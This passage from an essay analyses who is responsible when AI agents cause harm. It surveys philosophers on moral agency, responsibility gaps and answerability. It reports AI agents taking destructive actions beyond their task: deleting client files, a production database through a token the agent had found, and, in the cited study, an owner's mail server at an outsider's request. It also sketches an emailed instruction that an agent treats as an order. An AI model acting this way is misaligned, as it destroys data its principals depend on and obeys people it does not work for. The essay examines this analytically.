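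Floridi uses three examples to defend separating moral agency from responsibility. Parents judge what small children do as good or bad before the children are responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog does good, though to the dog the search is a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father but did, so he was the source of an evil for which he was not responsible. The children are the best example. Oedipus is a poor model for software because he was an ordinary responsible adult with an excuse, and he was horrified when he learned the truth.

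Véliz rejects the separation because, she says, calling something a moral agent already treats it as a proper target of praise or blame. Much of this disagreement is about the term "moral agent", since both sides would repair the file agent rather than scold it. But she also worries that calling algorithms moral agents will let the people who design and use them escape blame. This could well happen if a company withdrew a faulty agent and treated the matter as closed. It does not have to happen, because an office can disconnect the agent and still question the manager.

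### Acting wrongly and being responsible

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. Semler distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, whom others can properly hold responsible. A five-year-old who lies to get his sister into trouble might be a deontic agent, since his lie was wrong but few people would hold him fully responsible. A gust of wind that blows down a house is not even a deontic agent, because it does nothing wrong.

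Semler's deontic agents have to meet a higher standard than Floridi's sources of evil. They must act intentionally, which requires mental states, and they must have some moral competence. Semler argues that existing AI systems have no mental states on either of two main theories of mental states, and that they respond only minimally to moral reasons. On this account, the file agent caused harm when it deleted the records, but it did not act wrongly.

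The file agent may meet the requirement of mental states, since it has states that work like beliefs and goals, and on some accounts of the mind this is enough. The requirement of moral competence is harder for it to meet. It deleted the records without any sign that it had considered what the clients would lose.

### The comparison with corporations

Jer Crane of PocketOS blamed Railway more than the AI agent for his lost data. Railway is a company and has no experiences beyond those of the people in it, yet Crane's complaint made sense. If people can sensibly blame a company, a lack of consciousness does not seem to rule out blaming a machine.

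In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the practice of holding groups responsible. Their definition of an agent, which Dai quotes, requires the same belief-like and goal-like states as minimal agency, plus the capacity to act on them. A company has belief-like states in its accounts and reports, goal-like states in its plans, and the capacity to act through its staff. List and Pettit consider an agent fit to be held responsible if it meets three further conditions, none of which mentions experience: it faces a choice between right and wrong, it has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and it has the control needed to choose between them.

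A group's decision can differ from what most of its members think, so blaming the members is not always as simple as it may seem. For example, a committee of three might have a rule to delete a batch of records only if the clients have left and the law no longer requires the records.

| | Have the clients left? | Is the law satisfied? | Delete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
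| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two questions separately, both pass by two to one and it deletes the records, although two of the three members think it should keep them. If the deletion turns out to be a mistake, it is natural to say the committee was at fault, because most of its members disagreed with the decision.

The comparison with companies is a problem for Véliz and Himma. A company as such feels neither pain nor shame, so their arguments would exempt companies as well as machines. The comparison also weakens an argument by the philosopher Charles Taylor that Dai discusses. Taylor holds that a machine has only "derivative" purposes, which it gets from its users. The same run of a program counts as calculating the payroll for one user and the digits of pi for another. But a company also gets its purposes from people, such as its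 founders and owners, so having derivative purposes cannot be enough to exempt something from blame.

Véliz and Himma can answer that a company responds to reasons and blame through its members, and the file agent has no members. When Crane's complaint reaches Railway, an engineer can see that it is fair, feel embarrassed, and argue for keeping backups somewhere else. If Railway were fined, its owners would mind losing the money.

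If unconscious programs gradually replaced everyone at the company, including the owners, it would still keep accounts, hold votes and pursue its plans, so it would still fit List and Pettit's definition of an agent. But blaming it would seem about as odd as blaming the file agent. This suggests that blaming the original company made sense largely because of its people. The corporation example therefore shows that a responsible agent need not have experiences of its own, but not that there can be responsibility where nobody has any experiences.

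List and Pettit's conditions are still a useful test for the file agent. It faced a morally significant choice, since deleting live records harms clients. Dai doubted in 2024 that language models had the necessary control, because a model that writes "A is better than B" has not done A by writing it. That doubt does not apply to agents that run commands. At PocketOS, the model's text was the command that deleted the database. The judgement condition remains in doubt, because it requires the system to understand what is right or wrong about its options.

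### When blaming a machine would make sense

Future systems might meet that condition. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) does not rule out a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. It uses James Moor's four levels of ethical agent, illustrated with toasters. One toaster burns your hand, so it merely has an ethical impact. Another has a warning light because its designer thought about safety. A third, hypothetical toaster turns on the light because it has deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn you. A full ethical agent, the fourth level, would also have consciousness and free will.

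The third toaster deliberates about only one thing, whereas Formosa and colleagues would want a system that could identify and weigh moral considerations in a wide range of new cases, probably by combining explicit principles with learning from examples. They offer this as a possibility worth exploring and concede that such a system might only appear to deliberate. Véliz denies that such a system is possible, because she thinks identifying ethical problems and responding to them adequately requires sentience.

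Tanmay and colleagues, whose work Dai cites, gave GPT-4 a psychological test of moral development and found that it scored in the range of a graduate student. Dai objects that answers to hypothetical dilemmas are no evidence of what a system would actually do.

A better test would be conduct. Suppose a later file agent, told to clear out old files, kept the file of a client who was in the middle of a lawsuit because losing the file would hurt his case. Suppose it did this however the manager phrased the order, and acted similarly in situations its developer had never trained it for. It would then be reasonable to say that the agent recognised a moral reason. To be morally responsible, it would also need enough control for that recognition to stop it from deleting the file.

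Something would also have to last long enough to answer for the deletion. Claude apologised to William Baude for deleting his lecture notes, but unless the product saves something from the conversation, the next conversation starts with no trace of the apology. To be blameworthy, a machine would have to remember what it did, be able to assess the criticism, and change because the criticism was correct. When an engineer retrains a model after an incident, the model changes without any of this happening.

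Whether such a machine would also need feelings depends on what it means to blame someone. If it means judging that they could see a good reason and ignored it, these abilities seem to be enough, and Semler is right that consciousness is not required. If it means resenting them and wanting them to feel guilty, Véliz and Himma are right that the machine would have to be able to feel. The office's file agent has shown neither the abilities nor the feelings, so blaming it for the deleted records makes no sense on either account.

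## Whether anyone is to blame: the responsibility gap argument

If it makes no sense to blame the file agent, people will look to the manager who gave the order and the developer who built the product. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, it is often unjust to blame its user or its maker either. His paper, *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name.

### The argument from learning machines

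Matthias begins with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. If someone lights a candle in the normal way and it burns her house down, she is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Control passes from the maker to the user because a manual, or common knowledge in the case of candles, lets the user predict what the product will do. Sometimes neither is at fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and each radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

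Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that steers itself and learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it uses these records to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician can say that she did not steer it there. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after landing. The general argument goes roughly as follows:

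1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so its behaviour depends on what it meets as well as on its original program.
3. Its maker and its user therefore cannot predict or prevent some of the things it does.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for those things.
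5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
6. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do, although our sense of justice demands that somebody should be.

Matthias says little about whether a machine could be responsible, but it seems safe to assume that present systems like the file agent cannot be. He spends most of the paper on why people cannot predict what a learning machine will do. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of facts, so engineers can only test it and watch. Some systems also keep learning while they are in use. For example, the software for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower has to adapt by trial and error when a conference fills the 34th floor for a week. If it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, that is not a defect in the usual sense,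 because the system could not learn without making mistakes. Matthias also thought that people would not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

The file agent fits this argument only partly, because it did most of its learning before the office bought it and may learn nothing there beyond a few saved notes. But it was still unpredictable in the way the argument requires. Neither the manager nor the developer could have said which records it would delete, because the developer had never seen the office's files and the manager had not considered how a program might read the word "old".

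The argument depends mainly on its premise about control. If control requires predicting the particular deletion, the manager and the developer both escape blame, but they may not if it requires predicting only the kind of thing that might go wrong. A farmer who keeps a bull in a field with a public footpath cannot predict which walker it will charge, but people blame him if it injures one.

Matthias considers a similar point, that a lift maker might know that 97% of its lifts perform almost perfectly. He replies that this figure does not rule out errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible for them. He also grants that a maker who sold the lifts without proper warnings might be responsible for selling them, but he calls this "a different point". The two points are connected, though, if responsibility can pass from an act to its foreseeable results, as Sartorio's principle allows.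 On that principle, a developer who is to blame for releasing an agent that deletes files without asking can also be to blame for the deletions.

Matthias replies more convincingly that a safer machine may not exist. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Having an expert check each result would defeat the purpose, because the program is for places without experts. A healthy patient who gets a frightening diagnosis is harmed, but the designers could hardly have done better. The file agent's developer doesn't have that excuse, because the agent could have shown the manager a list first or moved the records to a folder from which she could restore them.

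But the cancer program also casts doubt on the argument's conclusion. Ordinary medical tests give false alarms too, and patients do not usually think that somebody must be to blame. The better the excuse everyone involved has, the more the harm looks like an accident. A responsibility gap exists only if everyone has a good excuse and people are still justified in demanding someone to blame, and it is hard to find both conditions in Matthias's examples.

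### Killer robots

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) presents a case in which the demand for a culprit is much stronger. An aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew the situation and had reasons for what it did, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or the effect on enemy troops who were watching. Sparrow asks who should be tried for this war crime and rules out each candidate in turn.

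The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it out accepts the risk. Sparrow's main reason for excusing the programmers is that an autonomous system can by definition make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

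Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed when he wrote. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more a weapon does, the less the officer's orders determine its actions. At some point, he argues, it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the weapon's choices. Sparrow also thinks the machine cannot be held responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

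Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but do not understand enough to be responsible for killing. He thinks that, for the foreseeable future, advanced weapons will also fall between instruments and responsible agents.

Sparrow's conclusion also depends on a premise about war, that fighting justly requires being able to hold someone responsible for each death. He argues that killing people without this treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for occasional accidents, but thinks armies should not use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. Simply declaring the officer responsible would be unjust to the officer.

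The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is excusing the commander. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that it might bomb surrendering soldiers is risking their lives, even if he cannot predict when it will do so. The comparison with child soldiers also weakens Sparrow's argument, because people readily blame the adults who send children to fight. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for what such weapons do. Sparrow could answer that a commander is to blame for using children, but not for each killing the children decide on. As with Matthias's lifts, the dispute is then about whether blame for an earlier choice extends to its results.

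Sparrow's ban does not apply to the office, even if his argument about who is responsible does. The manager and developer correspond roughly to the commander and programmer. But an office has no duty to ensure that someone deserves blame for every lost record. It owes its clients reasonable care, and probably compensation if the records disappear, and it can provide both even if no one is to blame.

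### The reply that there are no gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human is open to blame for it. They count companies and states, as well as machines, as artificial agents.

They think this definition contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it, a principle philosophers call "reason implies can". So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the other half of the definition.

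This needs more support, because the definition rules out only blaming humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take companies to be moral agents. If they are right, blame could be fitting for what a company did even though every member had an excuse. Such a case would meet both halves of the definition, but nobody would need to worry about it, because people could blame the company itself.

The contradiction arises only if the artificial agent is not a moral agent, and they have a simpler argument for that case. Such an agent is exempt from blame, as a young child is. Something bad has happened, but blame is not fitting for what the agent did, so no blame is missing. They suspect that people overlook this because people infer directly from a bad result that someone must deserve blame for it.

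Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think that people make an "anthropomorphic mistake" by imagining a human in the machine's place. Sparrow does this when he points out that a human who had bombed the surrendering soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich includes the comparison in his definition of a gap, which requires that a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Someone who thinks that the office would have blamed a clerk for the same deletions is making the same kind of comparison. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that the clerk is the wrong comparison, because he is a moral agent and the file agent is not. If a toddler deletes the family's holiday photographs, nobody thinks that blame is missing just because an adult would have deserved it.

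The toddler is a better comparison for the file agent than the storm, since a toddler also picks what to delete. An office that asked a toddler to clear out its files would be to blame for the result. This is the other half of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's reply, and they call it indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash by the time it happens, but he is to blame for it because he could have stayed out of the car. A person can also be indirectly to blame for damage someone else does, as when somebody sabotages a stranger's car. In the same way, designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators can be indirectly to blame for what a self-driving car does, even though none of them was present.

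Jer Crane of PocketOS mostly assigned blame this way, since Railway's storage of the backups and his own mistake with the key both came before the agent acted. For the deletion of the client files, the manager might be indirectly to blame for not asking to see a list, and the developer for not making the agent produce one. If neither choice was careless, the deletion was an accident.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also address a worry, raised by the philosopher Philip Pettit and others, that people could use artificial agents to escape blame. They answer that anyone who sets up an artificial agent to do wrong on their behalf is to blame for doing so. This covers deliberate schemes, but a developer that merely avoids finding out what its product might delete is a harder case. It may still be culpable for its ignorance, like John with the unread gym booklet.

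Indirect blame depends on what people could foresee when they made the earlier choice. The drunk driver is an easy case because everyone knows what alcohol does. A developer may not know what its agent will do with an access token it happens to find, so Matthias's point about prediction still matters, but now it affects whether the developer was careless in releasing the agent. A developer can be careless in that way without predicting the particular deletion. After incidents like the one at PocketOS, developers can hardly say that the general danger is unknown. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks seem right that most supposed gaps turn out to be cases of indirect blame or accidents once someone examines the earlier choices.

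Da Silva avoids the charge of contradiction by defining a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we strongly intuit there should be and how much we can assign to anyone under leading theories. Intuitions and theories can differ without contradiction. This definition also covers cases in which some people are to blame, but not enough. For example, the manager's failure to ask for a list was a small lapse, but the lost records might ruin a client. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to say that it is wrong to intuit that more blame is due. They would probably often be right, since great damage does not turn a brief lapse into a grave fault, but intuitions about this vary a good deal.

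### What the victim still wants

Suppose a client's records are lost, and he learns that the manager was careful and the developer had tested its product well. He might accept that nobody deserves blame and still feel that somebody should answer to him.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace disagreement about such feelings to disagreement about what makes someone responsible. On one view, a person's control and knowledge settle whether she is responsible, and other people's resentment is at best a good guide to those facts. The client's feeling could then be mistaken. On the other view, which comes from Strawson, people's practice of holding one another responsible determines who is responsible. The client's feeling then has more weight, but it is still not decisive. Toddlers would not become responsible if most people began to resent them, so defenders of this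 view say that a reaction counts only if it is fitting. That brings back the question of whether blame is fitting when everyone has a good excuse.

Either way, the client also wants an explanation, and the manager may owe him one even if she did nothing wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define gaps in terms of blame, so they explain why the client may have nobody to blame, but not what happens if nobody can give him an explanation. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that cases like this involve an abundance of responsible people rather than a lack of them, which would at least give the client somebody to ask.

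Blame has uses beyond satisfying victims. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) say that it expresses a community's commitment to its norms, discourages bad conduct and helps victims get compensation. If everyone who builds or runs a system usually has a good excuse, they have less reason to make it safe. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also want safer machines, but they think it is better to close "control gaps". A machine has a control gap if the control it has falls short of the moral control, meaning responsiveness to moral reasons, that it should have or imitate.

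### Dividing the idea

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one, and they distinguish four gaps. The first column below gives their names for the gaps, and the last shows how each applies to the office.

| Gap | What is missing | In the client-files case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The manager and the developer both have a good excuse |
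| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to one another | The manager cannot tell a client why his file counted as old |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | If the office were a benefits agency, it could not tell a claimant why his claim had vanished |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The product's designers think only about the hours it will save |

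These gaps have different causes. A doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis because she relied on an opaque program. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also cite Virginia Eubanks's reports of private contractors in the United States that could not or would not say why their welfare software had failed. Their silence was partly due to contracts and company secrets rather than the software. The gaps can therefore arise without machine learning, whenever enough people and organisations each contribute a small part. This is known as the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) goes further and argues that the responsibility gap from AI reduces to the problem of many hands and the problem of collective agency.

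Da Silva objects that grouping the four gaps under one name risks confusion, because solving the other three would leave the original problem in place. For example, a law that required explainable software might improve public accountability without producing anyone who deserves blame. That is true, but it is also a reason to distinguish the four gaps, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do. In the office example, it is doubtful whether there is any gap in blame, but if the manager cannot explain the deletion, her clients clearly lack an explanation they are entitled to. A readable log of the agent's steps would partly fix that, whether or not there is also a gap in blame.

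John Danaher, another philosopher of technology, described a "retribution gap" in 2016. Da Silva explains that this gap arises when people want to punish someone but nobody can properly be punished. Because it depends on what people want, it can exist even when no blame is fitting. The client may stay just as angry after being told that his loss was an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take up Danaher's warning that people may then want to punish a scapegoat. In the office, that might be the junior employee who installed the software.

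Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. In an epistemic responsibility gap, it is hard to identify who is to blame, and in a control misalignment, control is badly distributed. The PocketOS case arguably involved both. Crane, Railway and the makers of the agent could dispute whose choices had mattered most, and the agent had found a token that let it do far more than its task required.

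The revision is useful because each problem suggests its own remedy, such as better records of who decided what, or narrower permissions for the agent. But it will not satisfy those who think the original gap is real. Oimann and Tollon, who take no side on whether gaps exist, deny that tracing every link between cause and effect would solve the problem. A perfect record might show that nobody was careless. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would then say the client knows he has suffered an accident, while Matthias would say he has found a responsibility gap.

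### Whether some gaps are acceptable

A minority of philosophers accept that there are gaps but think we can live with some of them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept AI on similar terms, provided the technology reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. They object, however, that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. The objection is fair for the file agent, since there is no settled standard for how often such a program may delete the wrong record.

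Danaher went further in 2022, arguing that some gaps are desirable. Danaher's argument, as Da Silva summarises it, concerns tragic choices, where even the right decision does serious harm. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A doctor could pretend the choice is not tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or delegate it to a machine. Danaher thinks delegation is sometimes best, even if nobody is then responsible for the death, because it spares the doctor the guilt, causes the machine no anguish, and makes the right decision more likely.

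The best objection is that people still made a choice, only earlier. If the program favours younger patients, somebody decided that it should, or let it learn to do so without checking. The family of the patient who died can reasonably ask those people why. A hospital that regards the responsibility gap as a benefit has a reason to hide who those people are, and they then have less reason to take care over the rule. Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, argue that responsibility gaps create serious moral problems if nobody addresses them. They want the people involved to volunteer to take some responsibility, even for things they are not strictly to blame for.

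Danaher could reply that the hospital can answer for its policy while the doctor at the bedside is spared the guilt. That seems sensible, but it fills much of the gap by making the hospital responsible. His argument is also little help to an office that has lost its clients' records. Deciding which records to keep was not a tragic choice, because the manager could have kept the ones still in use without wronging anybody.

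## How responsibility is divided among users, deployers and developers

Three parties made choices that led to the loss of the client files. The manager was the user, the person who gave the agent its task. Her company was the deployer, which put the agent into service, gave it access to the records and decided how often to back them up. The developer built the product and let it delete files without asking. More than one company often fills the developer's role, as at PocketOS, where Cursor's agent ran on Anthropic's model. Even if blame for what a machine does usually goes back to earlier human choices, people still need a way to divide it among the parties who made them.

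### Acting together

In 2018 the philosopher Sven Nyholm suggested looking at how people share responsibility when they act together. Köhler (2020) explains this proposal in *Instrumental Robots* and then argues against it. Nyholm thinks current AI systems have "supervised agency", meaning that they pursue goals within a limited area and follow certain rules, while somebody with authority can stop them or take control. He regards this as a kind of collaborative agency, which means acting together with someone else.

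Nyholm's model is a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The robbery is the adult's idea, but the child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches and would give orders if necessary. The adult is responsible even though he does very little. Nyholm thinks the same is true of someone in a self-driving car who is ready to take over. In another version, the car's makers are responsible because they monitor it and keep updating its software so that it drives as they think it should.

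To find the responsible party, Nyholm asks who can start and stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. For the file agent, the answers are different parties. The manager could start and stop it, but the developer determined how it tidied up, and perhaps only the company's technical staff could read its logs. Nobody was watching while it ran. Under the collaborative model, it is clear who is responsible only when one party does most of the supervising.

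Köhler accepts that AI systems have supervised agency but denies that people act together with them. Two people who go for a walk together share an intention that two strangers who happen to walk side by side lack. On Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, each person must intend that they both do the thing, and do it through plans that fit with the other's, and both must know all this. A self-driving car can work well without any of it. The car aims at an address, the passenger intends to use the car to get home, and neither needs an intention about what "we" are doing. Other accounts make collaboration with a machine even harder. Margaret Gilbert's requires the partners to take on obligations to each other, and John Searle's treats shared intentions as a biological feature.

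Köhler seems right about the file agent, which got one message and then worked alone. The case is less clear for an agent that spends an afternoon revising a plan with its user, and Köhler does not rule out that some AI system could meet Bratman's conditions. But even if one did, this would hardly change who is responsible, because the humans bear all the responsibility when their partner cannot bear any, as in the robbery with the child.

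### Using an agent as an instrument

According to Köhler, an adult who uses a child to commit a robbery is responsible for it because the child is his instrument, and people also use AI systems as instruments. An instrument can be an agent, as when people ride horses, keep cats to control mice or train dogs to find drugs. People already have norms about who is responsible when such an animal does harm.

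A breeder who sells police dogs must train them well enough for the job, make sure a handler can control them, and tell the buyer about the risks. The handler must know what the dog might do, keep it away from bystanders, and avoid using it where the danger is too great. A breeder or handler who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog bites somebody. Köhler applies the same duties to the designers and users of AI systems. In his view, the instrument's agency doesn't matter morally by itself. If a dog and a randomly behaving machine each have a five percent chance of injuring a bystander, he sees no moral difference between using them.

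Köhler does not think unpredictability creates a special problem either. Nobody can predict a chess program's moves, but they do no harm. Sending out an armed robot whose behaviour nobody can predict is reckless, so whoever sends it is responsible. Most systems are more like a reliable guard dog, whose owner can expect it to behave well but cannot rule out a bite. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, he calls the harm an accident.

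The questions this account raises about the file agent are sensible, but they are harder to answer than the comparison with dogs suggests. Köhler says that users should meet stricter standards with AI than with animals because they have much more control over it and can assess its risks better. This seems doubtful for the manager. Even a new dog handler knows that dogs bite, and many dogs growl first. The manager had no such general knowledge of file agents, and this one gave no warning. People have also had thousands of years to work out what a careful dog owner does, while Köhler grants that the exact norms for AI need more research. Until those norms exist, the office can learn from the ethics of tool use that it must take care, but not how much testing is enough.

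Deployers can also be responsible. If a police force gives a dog to an officer who has never handled one, the force deserves much of the blame if the dog bites someone. Similarly, a company that gives its staff a file agent with full access to the records, but doesn't train them to use it, is more at fault than a manager who uses the agent as everyone else there does.

### An account owed without fault

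On Köhler's account, if everyone has taken proper care, the client has suffered an accident for which no one is responsible. Kiener agrees that there may be nobody to blame, but he argues that several people would still be answerable to the client. An answerable person has to give her reasons, which goes beyond reporting what happened as an eyewitness could. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this "strict" answerability because it does not require fault.

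Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe the special regret that people feel about harm they have caused, but Kiener uses it to study responsibility. The driver caused the accident, and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. The child's parents can therefore ask him to account for himself, and he must reply. He can simply say that he took care, could not have prevented it, and is sorry. He owes them this even if they already know that he was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

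Many philosophers would disagree. David Shoemaker, for instance, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was fine. Kiener's argument against this view starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner:

1. When someone fails to do what he had reason to do, even with a good excuse, the reason does not disappear. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who could not take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.
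2. The driver took every precaution, but the precautions were meant to keep people safe, and someone got hurt anyway.
3. He therefore has reason to do the next best thing for the family.
4. Dismissing the accident as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be callous and would add an insult to the harm.
5. Answering the family's questions avoids that insult and recognises that they have a claim on him, so it is at least part of the next best thing.

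Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. One could accept that the driver should speak to the parents but call this decency rather than responsibility. David Enoch similarly holds that the driver is not responsible at first but ought to take responsibility by an act of will. If answering were only a kindness and the driver refused, the parents could be disappointed in him but could not demand an answer. They seem to be able to demand one, which supports Kiener.

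Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, under which a person must pay even if she proves she took care. An answerable person can escape blame by showing that she took care, but she has to answer to show it.

Kiener then replaces the driver with software. When an autonomous lorry hits a pedestrian, many people have contributed. Engineers wrote the software, and testers simulated unusual situations. Compliance officers checked the lorry against the regulations, and interface designers decided how it would alert the user, who may not have been paying attention. All of them had a general duty to guard against crashes, and most had specific duties from their jobs. Each person whose work contributed to the crash meets both of Kiener's conditions, which is why he thinks AI makes responsibility abundant.

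In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, and both the software and the tyres were necessary for the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it, so Carol cannot excuse herself by pointing to Dan. He follows Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility is not like a pie, where each extra person means a smaller slice for everyone else. A larger contribution may give someone a stronger duty to answer, or make it right to ask them first, but the others are still answerable.

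This fits the client files well, since the records would have survived if either the manager's instruction or the agent's reading of "old" had been different. The causal condition is harder to apply to omissions, which Kiener deliberately leaves aside. Many complaints about the deletion are about such failures. The manager did not ask for a list, her company did not keep enough backups, and the developer did not include an approval step. Some of these omissions are easy to redescribe as acts. The developer, for example, released a product that deletes files without asking. But a full version of the theory would have to explain when failing to prevent a loss counts as causing it.

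### Whether everyone's answer satisfies anyone

Kiener concedes that so much responsibility is hard to handle in practice. Nobody can question every engineer, tester and official after each accident, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unfair. He suggests that a suitable person can volunteer to take responsibility. She thereby gives others permission to hold her answerable, so singling her out is no longer unfair.

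Suppose that forty people write to a client whose records have disappeared, and each truthfully says that they did their part carefully and are sorry. The client learns that nobody was careless, but not why his file counted as old. Kiener's theory does not guarantee that he will find out, because an answerable person need not be able to explain in detail. The lorry driver's words matter to the parents partly because he was driving. An apology from someone who tested the file agent two years ago and has never heard of the client would probably just puzzle him.

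He would be better off with one person who has read the agent's log, has asked the developer about it and can promise a change. Kiener's volunteer could be that person, but only if she has the information and the authority. A company that chooses its own volunteer may be tempted to send someone junior who has neither. Making everyone answerable is therefore useful mainly because it gives the others a reason to cooperate. If the developer's engineers also owe him an answer, they cannot refuse to help the company find out what happened.

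Assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome was difficult before AI. This is called the problem of many hands, an idea that an article on AIhub attributes to Dennis Thompson. Outsiders sometimes cannot discover who did what, and even when everyone knows, each contribution may be too small or too innocent to deserve much blame.

Llorca Albareda argues that the responsibility gap from AI reduces to either the problem of many hands or that of collective agency, depending on what an AI system is. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as part of a responsible collective. If it is a moral agent without responsibility, or not a moral agent at all, the responsibility must lie somewhere among the people around it, which is the problem of many hands. On this view, AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as huge datasets and the criteria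 used in training, and it adds scale, because there are so many systems in so many places. Da Silva notes that philosophers also claim to find responsibility gaps in governments and corporations, which fits this argument.

For the file agent, this would make the lost records a case of many hands. We can test this claim by imagining a single inventor who builds a learning machine, trains it on her own data and uses it alone at home. If it injures a visitor in a way she could not have predicted, the problem of many hands does not arise, but we can still ask whether she had enough control to deserve blame. Llorca Albareda's reduction therefore seems to leave out part of Matthias's original question. It does explain why the question is much harder to answer for commercial products, where hundreds of people each had a little control.

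With some current agents, it is unclear even who the user was. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents that handled email and files, found that they had no reliable way to tell their owner from other people who wrote to them. A language model receives instructions and ordinary text in the same form, and the owner's status is just another piece of that text. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, most recent or most insistent. One agent, acting on a request from someone other than its owner, deleted the owner's entire mail server. The study lists who might be responsible, without choosing among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers of the framework that gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model. It adds that responsibility becomes even harder to trace when one agent's action sets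 off another's.

Something similar could easily happen in the office. If a client writes, "Please get rid of my old address," and the agent reads the inbox while clearing out files, it might treat the email as an order and delete his record. The client would be the requester, although he never meant to use the agent. The manager would be its nominal user, and the company would have decided to let it read the inbox. *Agents of Chaos* recommends that builders and deployers at least state what human oversight exists and what it cannot achieve. In this example, the company seems most at fault, because it let an agent that could delete records read an inbox that anyone can write to.

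### The claim that full accountability is impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of humans and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility for a result among the members of a group:

1. Attributability: a member bears responsibility only for a result that it helped to cause.
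2. Foreseeability: a member's share cannot be larger than the probability with which it could have predicted the result.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share is above some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one machine, each influencing the next. It assumes that each machine's behaviour combines what its human supervisor would do with what the machine does by itself. It also assumes that members can foresee a result to some degree if and only if they can affect it, and that the loop settles into a stable state.

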